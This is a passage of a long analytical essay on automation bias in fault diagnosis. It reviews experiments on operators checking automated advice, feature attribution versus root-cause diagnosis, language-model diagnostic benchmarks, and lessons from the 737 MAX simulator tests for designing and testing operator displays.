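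Experiments with this one simulation have produced very different error rates. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. In their own work, the figure was 43 per cent in the first experiment and, in the second, 20 per cent among participants who had not seen the aid fail before. The groups were small, so chance explains some of the spread. Even so, the true rate is probably above 50 per cent where the observed rate was 74 per cent, and below 35 per cent where it was 20 per cent. None of these figures is a reliable estimate for a real control room.

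### Effort, workload and reliability

People check less when checking takes more work. In the 2012 experiment, participants made 97.6 per cent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, 93.1 per cent for harder ones and 91.1 per cent for those that required interventions. The drop for the hardest faults occurred mainly among people whose aid carried out the actions for them. They usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions that would have shown which of the two possible faults was present. They also ordered repairs after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other users, although everyone received the same diagnoses.

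In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. They report that both experts and novices have this problem and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Operators can reasonably check an aid less as it proves reliable. With the tank's costs from the previous section, looking under it isn't worthwhile once fewer than about 1 in 100 diagnoses misses a leak. People in Wiczorek and Manzey's simulated chemical plant behaved somewhat like this when they acted on red alarms, which were mostly true, without checking them.

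A longer run of correct diagnoses did not clearly make people more careless. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, 6 of 22 participants with no experience of failure followed a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two hours of work may be too short to show what happens over several years in a control room.

A study of medical prescribing software offers a comparison in which people could easily check whether an alert was valid. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 medical students a simulated prescribing system with a standard drug reference built in. They told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

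Students left out the safe medicine in 64 per cent of cases when the software raised a false alert, compared with 7 per cent without any alerts. They also missed 78 per cent of the dangerous prescriptions when the software failed to flag them, compared with 49 per cent when they had no software. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made a significant difference.

Unlike control room operators, who have to interpret changing readings, students in the medical experiment could consult an authoritative drug reference that didn't change while they read. Leaving out a medicine may also feel like the cautious choice, while an operator may have no action that feels safe. The two results on complexity don't contradict each other, because the complicated medical cases contained more facts to consider, whereas the difficult AutoCAMS faults needed more steps to check one diagnosis.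 The medical experiment still shows that accessible evidence and a clear instruction to use it are not enough to ensure that people check automated advice.

### One diagnosis or three?

How much operators check also depends on what the aid displays. *Data or interpretations* (Müller, Gögel and Bönsel, 2020) compared three ways of displaying information in a computer-based experiment on faults in a packaging machine. Participants saw only sensor data, sensor data with three possible interpretations, or only the most likely interpretation. Before submitting a diagnosis, they could open process parameters, one of which indicated the cause.

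Participants with only sensor data worked inefficiently. Those given a single interpretation were the fastest when it was correct, even though they checked the parameters thoroughly. When it was wrong, they were three times slower than those with only sensor data. Participants given three interpretations, one of which was always correct, were almost as efficient as those given a single correct one.

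A wrong suggestion can therefore delay even people who check it, because it may send them looking in the wrong place. Suppose finding a fault takes 60 seconds with sensor data alone, 30 with a correct single interpretation and 180 with a wrong one. If a fraction *w* of the single interpretations are wrong, the average time is 30 + 150*w* seconds, which is faster than sensor data alone if fewer than one in five is wrong. If finding a fault with three interpretations takes 35 seconds, a single interpretation is faster only if fewer than one in thirty is wrong.

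Müller and colleagues conclude that showing several interpretations seems to be the best choice, which supports showing the tank's whole ambiguity group instead of just F1 READS HIGH. But the three-interpretation display had an advantage in the experiment because it always included the right answer. If the list omits the true cause, such as the hose left running into the tank, an operator could lose as much time as with a single wrong diagnosis, or more.

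Making one suggestion more prominent doesn't necessarily make people accept it uncritically. In *Kooperative Störungsdiagnose durch Bediener und Assistenzsystem für Verarbeitungsanlagen* (2016), Oehm, Müller and colleagues had 40 students diagnose faults in a machine that presses sheets of card into cups. For each faulty cup, an assistance system offered five past cases, each with a solution and a rating supposedly given by an earlier operator. Half of the students saw the ratings as conspicuous graphics, like the stars on a shopping website, and the other half saw them in words.

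The top-rated case was correct for eight of the ten cups. For the other two, the machine's settings differed from those in the top-rated case, and students had to notice this and choose a lower-rated case. Students with graphic ratings did not check less than those with verbal ratings. They asked for additional information 15.0 times on average, compared with 14.4 for the verbal group, and their error rate was 14 per cent, compared with 16 per cent.

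Students also did no worse when the top-rated case was wrong. They made errors on 11 per cent of these cups and 19 per cent of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ten cups may be too few for people to become complacent, and the students believed the ratings came from other operators. The result gives little reason to avoid prominent ratings, but operators may still rely too much on a diagnosis produced by software.

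### Training with real failures

The best-supported remedy is to let operators experience the aid being wrong. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, 44 of the 88 participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Between the two failures, the first group also made 97.4 per cent of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. The extra checks did not significantly delay their repair orders.

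This training therefore takes little extra time, perhaps one more fault in a simulator session. Few operators would encounter a wrong diagnosis on the job. If an aid is wrong once in a thousand diagnoses and an operator receives two a week, the operator would wait almost ten years on average for a wrong one.

Training has to include the kinds of failure that designers are worried about. Bahner and colleagues found that when the aid missed faults in training, people watched the system more closely but did not check diagnoses more. They cite an earlier experiment in which wrong diagnoses in training improved how people checked diagnoses but not how they watched the system. Operators need practice with both missed faults and wrong diagnoses. Closer watching adds continuing work, since participants who had seen the aid miss faults opened almost five more readings a minute while nothing appeared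 to be wrong.

It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. The two participants who repeated the mistake both did so after 20 correct diagnoses rather than five, but two people are too few to show that the benefit fades. Participants' trust in the aid recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, while their rate of checking stayed almost as high. An employer who wants to know whether training still works should therefore watch what operators check instead of asking how much they trust the aid.

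Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes, more pessimistically, that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits the experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", because a few people still followed the wrong diagnosis after experiencing a failure. General lessons about AI may also be less effective than experience with a particular aid. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had received AI-literacy training.

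### Accountability and explanations

Telling people that they are responsible for a decision does not always seem to make them check automated advice more carefully. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with help from AI. Those who read about possible system errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly, but those who read that the decision was their responsibility did not. The result may not carry over to a control room, where operators face alarms and a process that can get worse while they think.

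Kupfer and colleagues also cite flight simulations in which automation bias fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This may mean that accountability reduces the bias when it applies to something specific, and that a general reminder does little. A plant could ask operators to note which reading confirmed a diagnosis. Writing one line might take 10 seconds. There is time for this during a slow leak, but not during an engine failure at take-off.

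In another flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues describe, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals, so adding a second person doesn't reliably prevent it. People who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

Pressure to check can also go too far if it leads people to reject good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for physicians without it and 92 per cent for the model alone. People can therefore use an aid badly even when they don't follow wrong advice, though the scores alone don't show whether these physicians ignored correct answers or seldom got them from the model.

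There is little evidence here that explanations make people check a diagnosis, though they are often proposed for this. In the study by Lyell and colleagues, prescribing alerts gave specific details about the supposed error, and students still followed most of the false alerts. The experiment didn't test alerts without these details, so it doesn't show whether they helped or made things worse. An explanation also takes time to read, and if it comes from the same mistaken reasoning as the diagnosis, it gives the operator no independent evidence.

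A more promising form of explanation would name a reading that could prove the diagnosis wrong. The AutoCAMS aid could have displayed this:

NITROGEN FLOW FOR THIS FAULT: STANDARD
MEASURED NITROGEN FLOW: LOW

Participants who looked at the low flow and remembered it as standard might then have noticed the conflict. It would take a second or two to read. This design suggestion follows from the mistakes people made, and none of these experiments tested it.

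### Cheaper checks and compulsory pauses

Making checks easier should help, because people skipped the interventions most often. For the tank, a moisture reading on the same screen as the diagnosis would save the operator a walk. But the possible gain is modest, since even the simplest AutoCAMS faults, which took two clicks to check, came only 6.5 percentage points above the hardest. An easy check also won't help an operator who looks at the evidence without taking it in. The check must still meet the earlier requirements for a checkable indicator, including independence from the readings behind the diagnosis.

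A compulsory pause gives people time to check a diagnosis but doesn't ensure that they do. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others in which an aid diagnosed a fault and then acted automatically unless the participant vetoed it within a fixed time. These participants spent longer checking than those whose aid left them to act themselves. But they were also guaranteed time to check, and practice affected the results, so the comparison doesn't establish that the pause made them more careful. A 30-second pause also delays every repair by 30 seconds, even when the diagnosis is right.

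### Asking for the operator's own diagnosis first

An operator who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the automated one cannot simply copy it, and has a reason to look again if the two disagree. Sánchez similarly proposes that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting AI, but presents this as a conceptual framework, without evidence that it improves patients' outcomes.

Oehm and colleagues offer some evidence on how much time checking takes. In interviews after the cup-making experiment, some students said they had started with the assistance system's cases, while others had first looked for the cause themselves on the machine's control screen and then used the system to confirm it. Those who started with the system were more than 20 per cent faster. However, the students chose their own approach, so the slower group may have been slower with either one.

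If an operator takes 85 seconds when diagnosing first and 68 when starting with the aid, diagnosing first adds 17 seconds per fault. Processing and packaging lines stop about every four and a half minutes on average, according to the same paper. Even with 60 stoppages in a shift, the operator would lose 17 minutes. On the tank, where a real leak may occur once a year, the delay would hardly matter.

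Diagnosing first might also preserve the skill operators need to check an aid. Evidence that they lose this skill is mixed. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, participants worked without the aid for the final 40 minutes and diagnosed faults at least as well as they had at the beginning. But those whose aid had carried out the actions for them did not get better at controlling the oxygen by hand, while the other aid users did.

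Müller and colleagues found that highly processed information made it harder to learn what caused faults in the packaging machine. In medicine, Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of doctors who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of cases before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent after a period of routine AI use. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop, and spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from working out why a tank's level is falling.

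A plant could ask for the operator's own diagnosis on only some faults, say one in ten, which would cut the 17 minutes to less than two. The plant should choose faults where a short delay is harmless and tell operators that the aid will withhold its diagnosis on some faults, so that they don't take a missing diagnosis to mean the aid found nothing wrong.

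## Where do automated and human judgements of cause differ?

An operator who diagnoses a fault before seeing the software's answer will sometimes disagree with it. The diagnosis or the answer may be wrong, or they may address different questions. The operator is doing fault attribution, which means assigning an abnormal condition to a particular cause or component. Many machine-learning tools instead display feature attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to the model's output. Operators can easily confuse the two on a screen because inputs are usually named after the equipment they measure.

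### What a feature score measures

SHAP, a widely used method, gives each input a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. According to *Causal-Copilot* (2025), which describes an AI agent for causal analysis, the value is an input's marginal contribution to a prediction across all possible combinations of inputs. For input *i* out of *n* inputs, the formula is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

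The sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their actual readings and the others have baseline readings. If the inputs switch from their baseline to their actual readings one at a time in random order, the first bracket is the chance that exactly those in *S* switch before *i*, so the Shapley value is the average change in the output when *i* switches.

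Suppose a model watches a pump through a pressure transmitter and a flow transmitter. It outputs 1, meaning a pump fault, only when both read low, and otherwise outputs 0. Both now read low, and the baseline is a normal reading. Either low reading alone leaves the output at 0, and the two together raise it to 1. For pressure,

*φ* = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5,

and flow also gets 0.5.

But the pump is running normally. The two transmitters share a power supply, which has failed and made both read low. The scores are still 0.5 and 0.5, and they correctly describe how the model reached its output. The power supply has no score because it isn't an input to the model, so even exact scores cannot identify it as the cause.

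The scores also depend on the baseline. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025), a paper on semiconductor manufacturing defects, criticises standard Shapley values because they are sensitive to an arbitrary baseline. For the pump, an engineer might use random past readings as the baseline instead of normal ones. If pressure was low 10 per cent of the time and flow was low 50 per cent of the time, pressure now scores 0.675 and flow 0.275. Pressure looks more than twice as important as flow, although the model and the current readings are the same.

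That calculation treats pressure and flow as independent, but on a real pump they often fall together. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) says that many attribution methods make similar assumptions, which makes them less reliable for finding root causes. These methods may base a score on combinations of readings that the plant never produces.

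Feature scores can still help an engineer locate a fault. In *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023), the highest-scoring inputs for two chemical-process faults were the variables known to be at the root of those faults. One was the temperature of a stripper, a column that separates out part of a liquid mixture. The score is useful when a sensor sits close to the cause, but it does not identify what made the temperature change.

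### Evidence that only one side has

People can look, listen and ask questions to find evidence that software may not receive. *Diagnosing Faults in Different Technical Systems* (2023), which draws on interviews with nine experts on cars and packaging machines, describes a realistic scenario in which chocolate bars come out of a packaging machine broken. The diagnostician first checks an area of the machine that has broken bars before, pushing a bar through by hand to feel the strain. That area and the rest of the machine are working properly. The diagnostician then notices fine cracks in the incoming bars and learns from production staff that something went wrong in earlier steps.

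Software that received only the packaging machine's sensor data would have had no direct evidence of the cracks. The diagnostician's first guess shows how people favour familiar faults. Starting with a familiar fault is reasonable, and the diagnostician avoided fixating on it by testing the idea and dropping it.

In the car scenario, the fault memory shows too much air in the fuel mixture and a malfunctioning lambda sensor, which measures oxygen in the exhaust. The mechanic follows the expert system's instructions for testing the sensor and finds that it works. The system offers no other cause, so the mechanic uses knowledge of how the engine works to list further possibilities, then takes electrical measurements to find the broken component.

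Language models reduce this gap somewhat, because they can read manuals and logs as well as numbers. *AI-Enhanced Operator Assistance for UNICOS Applications* (2025) describes an assistant for a family of industrial control applications. When a user asked about a faulty device, the assistant retrieved its status code, looked up the code in the documentation and suggested a communication problem. This example illustrates what the assistant can do but does not test its accuracy. A similar assistant could also take recent maintenance into account, but only if someone had recorded it.

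People are poor at noticing weak patterns across many signals. Suppose a known fault makes 16 sensors each read one standard deviation high. None comes near an alarm limit of three standard deviations, so an operator would see 16 ordinary readings. If the sensors' noise is independent, the deviations add up to 16, but the standard deviation of their sum is only 4. A program that checks for this pattern would therefore measure a deviation of four standard deviations, which chance alone produces about once in 30,000 checks.

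### Effects that appear far from the cause

The largest deviation in a plant is often an effect of the fault rather than its cause. Suppose a partly blocked filter restricts the cooling water to a reactor. The temperature controller opens its valve from 60 to 90 per cent, which restores the flow. Temperature and flow now look normal, and the valve position stands out, although the valve is working correctly. A program that ranks parts by the size of their deviation would list the valve as the most likely cause, and a hurried operator might make the same mistake.

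Language models also have trouble with chains of causes. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on questions about building equipment. All 29 failed the same 144 of the 5,180 questions that asked for the right explanation or action. Of those 144, 32 concerned computer-room air conditioners, though only 280 of the 5,180 did. In a sample the researchers inspected, the correct answer often involved a chain of causes, such as an upstream sensor fault that made a compressor switch on and off.

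One remedy is to give the software a causal graph, a map of which variables affect which. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) uses SHAP only to select variables, then applies five algorithms that infer a graph from the data. *Causal-Copilot* can trace an abnormal reading back through such a graph to its possible causes.

This can fail in the cooling system. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that existing methods mostly assume static or linear systems and treat a failure as an outside disturbance added to a variable. A blocked filter instead changes the relation between valve position and flow. The filter also won't appear on the graph unless a sensor measures the pressure drop across it.

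### Lists that force a choice

The car's expert system considered only one possible cause and could not report that this cause was wrong. Adding "none of these" to a list of possible causes is an obvious improvement, but the software must also select it when it applies.

De Silva and colleagues tested language models on questions drawn from 118 rules that engineers wrote for equipment such as chillers and air handling units. Each rule links a set of sensor conditions to possible causes or repairs. In one version, the researchers reversed the comparisons, so that "below 15 per cent" became "above 15 per cent", and added "None of the above" as an option. The original answer no longer followed from the conditions. Each of the eight models chose "None of the above" on at most 24 per cent of these questions. Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored highest on the original questions, still gave the original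 answer 63 per cent of the time.

The researchers conclude that the models recognise the form of a rule more than they evaluate its conditions. The study did not test people on the reversed questions, so it doesn't show that people would do better. A technician who has seen the same alert a hundred times may not read its conditions closely either. The result is a reason for plants to test a diagnosis aid on faults missing from its list, as well as using the methods described earlier for detecting unknown faults.

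### Engineers and language models on the same questions

De Silva and colleagues also gave 40 of their original questions to nine engineering practitioners, who chose among four options without outside help. The practitioners averaged 45 per cent, with scores from 25 to 67.5. The 29 language models averaged 56 per cent, with scores from 25 to 80. Seven models scored higher than the best practitioner, but with only 40 questions, none of these differences was statistically significant.

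These figures measure agreement with experts, not correctness. An answer counted as right if it matched the one chosen by the experts who wrote the rule, and nobody inspected a machine to confirm the fault. For many rules, these experts had listed several actions as hypotheses for a technician to verify. The practitioners were not certified fault-detection specialists, as the experts were, so the test does not compare the models with the best human diagnosticians.

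On 12 of the 40 questions, none of the nine practitioners chose the official answer. Random guessing would have led to this on about three. The practitioners evidently preferred the same answers, which the researchers considered wrong. The researchers attribute this to a lack of specialist knowledge, and the leading model did choose the official answer on 10 of the 12. But some official answers were vague, such as "Larger AHU problem" for an air handling unit, and a practitioner could reasonably have preferred something more specific.

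The models' scores were also sensitive to changes in the questions. On a harder version with ten options, no model answered both the original and a reworded question correctly more than 51.5 per cent of the time. An operator who describes the same fault in different words on two shifts might therefore get different diagnoses.

### When a language model overrules a better program

A simulator can provide a cause that is known for certain, which the building questions lacked. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) used 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, covering normal operation and five faults. Seven recent language models diagnosed each run from a summary of 52 variables. A specialist program, trained on 300 other runs of the same plant, also diagnosed each run. The language models then saw the program's answer and gave a final diagnosis.

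The language models alone were right 64.7 per cent of the time and the specialist 83.3 per cent. When given the specialist's answer, the language models were right 77.4 per cent of the time, so an operator would have done better to read the specialist's answer directly. Choosing the right answer whenever either source had it would have raised accuracy to 92.8 per cent.

The language models mostly went wrong by rejecting good advice. Kim tried two changes to the instructions.

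| What the language model received | Accuracy | Correct specialist answers it failed to use | Correct answers of its own it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist's answer | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| The same again, with its own earlier diagnosis | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |

The models kept their earlier diagnosis more often when they were shown it, whether it was right or wrong. This may be partly because the diagnosis appeared just before the request for a decision. The result is still a reason for caution about asking operators to diagnose a fault before they see the software's answer, because they may become attached to their own diagnosis, but language models are only a weak guide to how people behave.

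Individual models differed widely in how often they deferred to the specialist. Working alone, Claude Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the specialist, but it accepted none of the 15 corrections it could have used. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97 per cent of its corrections but kept only a quarter of its correct answers when the specialist was wrong.

Kim told the models that the specialist's answer was not physical evidence, which may have encouraged them to discount it. The specialist also had to make enough errors for the study to be informative, so a different program might leave less room for improvement.

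No people took part in Kim's experiment. Kim cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, especially when making decisions. The meta-analysis was not specific to fault diagnosis.

Two studies of people working with automated diagnoses come from outside process control. *Chat Debugging* (2026) follows students who could use language models to find faults in real electronic circuits during a 30-minute exam. It relies mainly on qualitative analysis of chat logs and answer sheets, which is better suited to showing how students used the models than to comparing accuracy.

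In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), 21 software developers chose repairs for faults in neural networks, and the researchers took the correct repairs from the original bug reports. In three of the four scenarios, the diagnostic software named the right category of fault but the wrong root cause. Developers who saw these diagnoses still chose the correct repair in 26 of 33 attempts. People can therefore choose the right repair even if the diagnosis gets only the category right, at least when they can inspect the code and the problem isn't getting worse while they decide.

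### AURA, a diagnosis aid that asks questions

*A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes AURA, a system intended to combine the two kinds of evidence. It helps the pilot of a remotely operated underwater vehicle diagnose unexpected behaviour. *KoMMDia* (Rahm, Graube and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier concept for production lines that also used questions and answers between operator and software.

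AURA runs a digital twin, a physics simulation of the vehicle that receives the same commands. It subtracts the twin's heading, depth and other values from the vehicle's to obtain residuals, then combines these into one number:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

Here *x* is the list of current residuals, *μ* is their normal average and *Σ* describes how much they normally vary, separately and together. If two residuals usually rise together, *D*² becomes large when one rises alone, even if both stay within their usual ranges. When *D*² crosses a threshold, AURA reports an anomaly and starts a diagnosis.

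In AURA, a small language model first turns the sensor readings into a written description. A larger model then searches a chosen set of manuals and forums, ranks possible causes and shows the pilot the most likely one, with the evidence for it. The pilot can add facts that the sensors can't supply, challenge the reasoning or ask about another cause. Neither model can control the vehicle, and the pilot makes the final diagnosis. AURA then stores the readings with a description corrected to match the confirmed cause, and retrieves them when something similar happens.

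In the researchers' example, the compass shows a heading of 35 degrees when the twin predicts 2. With no stored cases, the small model reports only the two numbers. After a pilot confirms magnetic interference in a similar case, it describes the pattern as consistent with interference and gives a nearby metal structure or a miscalibrated compass as possible causes.

This state is also ambiguous, because the compass may be wrong or a snagged tether may have turned the vehicle by 33 degrees. If the tether turned the vehicle, the pilot should steer back, but if the compass is wrong, steering back would put the vehicle 33 degrees off course. A stored case of interference makes a sensor fault seem more likely, but it is not a test of the current compass reading. The pilot could compare the compass with a gyroscope or with a fixed object on camera.

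The researchers tested AURA on a real vehicle in a water tank, where they disturbed its thrusters or physically hindered it as it turned or changed depth. They stored five diagnosed cases and then introduced new disturbances of the same three types, repeating each type five times. An expert scored the small model's descriptions from 1 to 5 for how specifically they identified a cause. The average score rose from 2.7 with an empty database to 4.8 with the stored cases, and the conversation needed to reach a diagnosis fell from 6.2 turns to 1.8.

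This is good evidence that AURA can reuse an answer and shorten the conversation, but much weaker evidence that its diagnoses are right. The researchers caused the disturbances themselves, but did not report how often the final diagnosis matched the true cause. Each conversation ended when the pilot was more than 90 per cent confident. The scale also favours the stored cases, since a score of 3 requires the use of past events. The study had only one scorer, did not include a pilot working without AURA for comparison, and tested only types of fault that the database already covered.

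If a pilot confirmed a wrong diagnosis, it would also go into the database. Buchholz and colleagues argue that no single error can dominate, because AURA ranks all stored cases by similarity. That may be true of a large database, but the one they tested held only one case of hindered vertical motion, so if that case had been wrong, AURA would have had no better case to retrieve.

Slow faults may escape detection altogether. AURA allows for changing currents by moving the normal average *μ* a fraction *α* of the way towards each new residual while the pilot judges that all is well. If *α* is 0.05 and the compass drifts by 0.01 degrees per update, the gap between the residual and *μ* settles at 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2 degrees. After 3,000 updates the compass is 30 degrees wrong but the gap is still 0.2 degrees, so the pilot would have to notice the drift some other way.

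### What to do when they disagree

A source that is usually right is less reliable when another competent source disagrees with it. Kim's specialist program was right in 83 per cent of all cases. When it disagreed with the language model and one of them was right, it was the specialist 75 per cent of the time. If someone has to act at once, deferring to the better source is still the best simple rule, but it carries a one-in-four chance of error in these disagreements.

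A plant can improve on this by recording how often each of the software's diagnoses turns out to be right. If "pump fault" has been right 95 times in 100 and "sensor fault" only 60, operators have reason to defer to the first and question the second. *Designing for Human-Centred Decision Support Systems in PHM*, a design framework for predicting equipment failures, proposes more human input, including tacit knowledge of the equipment, as the software's uncertainty rises. This is sensible when the software can measure its own uncertainty, but operators would give the least scrutiny to wrong diagnoses that the software rated as near certain.

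In the example of the pump and its two transmitters, suppose the software reports a pump fault, but the operator can hear the pump running normally and suspects the power supply.

| Response | If the pump has failed | If the power supply has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the software and stop the pump for repair | The repair fixes the problem | A working pump stops and the plant loses its flow |
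| Follow the operator and replace the power supply | The plant goes without flow for longer | The readings recover |
| Measure the supply voltage | It is normal | It is too low |
| Switch to an identical standby pump | The flow and the readings recover | The flow continues but the readings stay low |

Measuring the voltage can distinguish between the two explanations because they predict different results. Both predict low pressure, so reading the pressure again would not distinguish between them. If the software is right 75 per cent of the time in such disputes and a wrong repair costs 100 units, a conclusive check is worth up to 25 units. The mechanic in the car scenario did the same kind of check when testing the lambda sensor before replacing it.

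Software can help here by showing evidence that distinguishes between the explanations. Kim also gave language models vibration data from damaged bearings, followed by wrong advice. The models abandoned correct answers less often, by about 25 percentage points on average, when the data included the frequency that each type of damage produces. Regrouping the chemical plant's readings by subsystem without adding information did not help.

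When there is no time to check which explanation is right, the operator can avoid the dispute by taking an action that is safe under both. Airbus's interim procedure for frozen angle-of-attack sensors took this approach, but it removed the aircraft's stall protection.

Switching to the standby pump is safe in both cases and also provides a check, because the readings recover only if the first pump was at fault. The switch takes little effort if the standby is ready to run, but it tests only the two explanations in dispute. If a blocked inlet pipe is restricting flow to both pumps, the readings will stay low and the operator will wrongly blame the power supply. A mechanical pressure gauge on the pipe, which needs no electricity, would reveal the mistake.

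## How can a display be tested before people depend on it?

A designer can simulate an ambiguous fault and watch what operators do. The test reveals more when the simulator reproduces the fault more completely. Boeing tested pilots' response to unwanted trim on the 737 MAX before the aircraft entered service, but the tests left out most of the alerts that the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crews later faced.

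### The 737 MAX simulator tests

Boeing's engineers moved the simulated stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that the MCAS software would command. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose dropped. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to this movement, whatever had caused it. The engineers therefore did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, so the pilots got no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude disagreement. The stabiliser trim safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not cover these effects either.

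Leaving out the other alerts made the diagnosis too easy. A pilot who notices only a turning trim wheel and a heavy column will probably think of a runaway stabiliser, which has its own procedure. The crews on the real flights had to recognise the same symptoms while other alerts pointed to a stall or an airspeed fault.

Boeing also made four assumptions about pilots, all consistent with FAA requirements and guidance. It assumed that they would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, that this would not take exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the column, and that they would follow the procedures they had memorised.

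Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to unwanted MCAS activation, so it classed it as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The class determines how much protection a design needs. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the current guidance, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, about one in a billion flight hours, and must not result from a single failure. A design that let one faulty sensor trigger MCAS could not have met that standard. Boeing's assumption therefore reduced the protection it had to provide in case pilots responded wrongly. After Boeing revised MCAS in 2016, its pilots reassessed the hazard in a motion simulator, and the class stayed the same.

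A small test with the complete fault would probably have exposed the problem. The NTSB found that the crews' responses on both accident flights, and on the Lion Air flight before the first accident, did not match Boeing's assumptions. Even if only one crew in three would have responded wrongly, the chance of ten crews all responding correctly would have been less than 2 per cent.

### The NTSB's recommendations and the FAA's response

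NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first two covered the 737 MAX and all other US-certified airliners. If a manufacturer assumed that pilots would respond to a failure immediately and correctly, it should consider every alert that might accompany the failure, then change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The third recommendation was to notify regulators in other countries.

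The next two recommendations were for the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, then write those methods into its rules. The last two were for design standards for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and better prioritised, followed by a requirement to install such tools. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air accident repeated all seven recommendations, according to a Senate Commerce Committee document.

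A search found neither the FAA's formal replies nor the current status of each recommendation, but the agency has made some relevant changes. It committed to evaluating its regulations, policy and industry standards on human-machine interfaces (FAA, 2022), in response to a committee whose recommendations included assessing multiple failure modes with the skills that crews can be expected to have.

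In August 2024 the FAA issued *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule to standardise how manufacturers assess the safety of aircraft systems. The rule addresses four long-standing NTSB recommendations from three accident investigations, according to Aviation Daily's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024). Recommendations described as "long-standing" may well predate 2019, so this doesn't show that the FAA has carried out any of the seven the NTSB made that year.

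The guidance that accompanies the rule comes closer to what the NTSB wanted. If a safety case depends on the crew, the manufacturer should verify that the system provides the indications for various causes and in various phases of flight. It should also verify that the crew will recognise them and can reasonably be expected to act successfully in time. If not, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

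Under the guidance, specialists can judge whether the indications are recognisable and the workload is acceptable, and complex situations only "may need" confirmation in a simulator or by another test. If the specialists are satisfied on both points, the manufacturer may still assume that the crew will respond correctly. Reviewers who considered only the trim wheel and the heavy column might have approved MCAS this way. The guidance will therefore help most when reviewers start from the faulty sensor and list everything it affects.

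The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) has also worked on better methods. Its review (GAMA, 2023) covered assumptions about flight crews and their response times, and led to *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (GAMA, 2024), on predicting crew errors during development, and *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (GAMA, 2025). The choice of pilots matters because a test pilot who expects a failure may find it much faster than an airline pilot on a routine flight.

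A certification memorandum summarised in ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* also sets out a method for validating assumptions about crew behaviour. The method covers how crews recognise and diagnose a failure, which existing guidance had left out. These publications should improve testing, but none of them is the design standard for diagnostic tools that the NTSB recommended.

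### A test for the tank

To test a display for the water tank, engineers should inject the root fault into the simulation and let the software produce all the symptoms. If they put a warning directly on the screen instead, they will learn whether operators understand it, but not whether it appears at the right time or what else appears with it.

Suppose the tank has two flow meters, two level sensors, a sight glass and a diagnosis aid. The test could include these cases:

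| What the engineers inject | What the aid displays | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| A leak of 2 litres a minute | Probable meter fault, leak not excluded | Look under the tank, find the leak and isolate the tank |
| F1 reads 2 too high | The same | Look under the tank, find no leak and test the meters |
| L1 and L2 both drift downwards | The same | Find no leak, then compare the level sensors with the sight glass |
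| A leak, with a wrong diagnosis | F1 reads high, leak excluded | Find the contradictory evidence and reject the diagnosis |
| A hose left running into the tank | No known fault fits | Find where the water is coming from |
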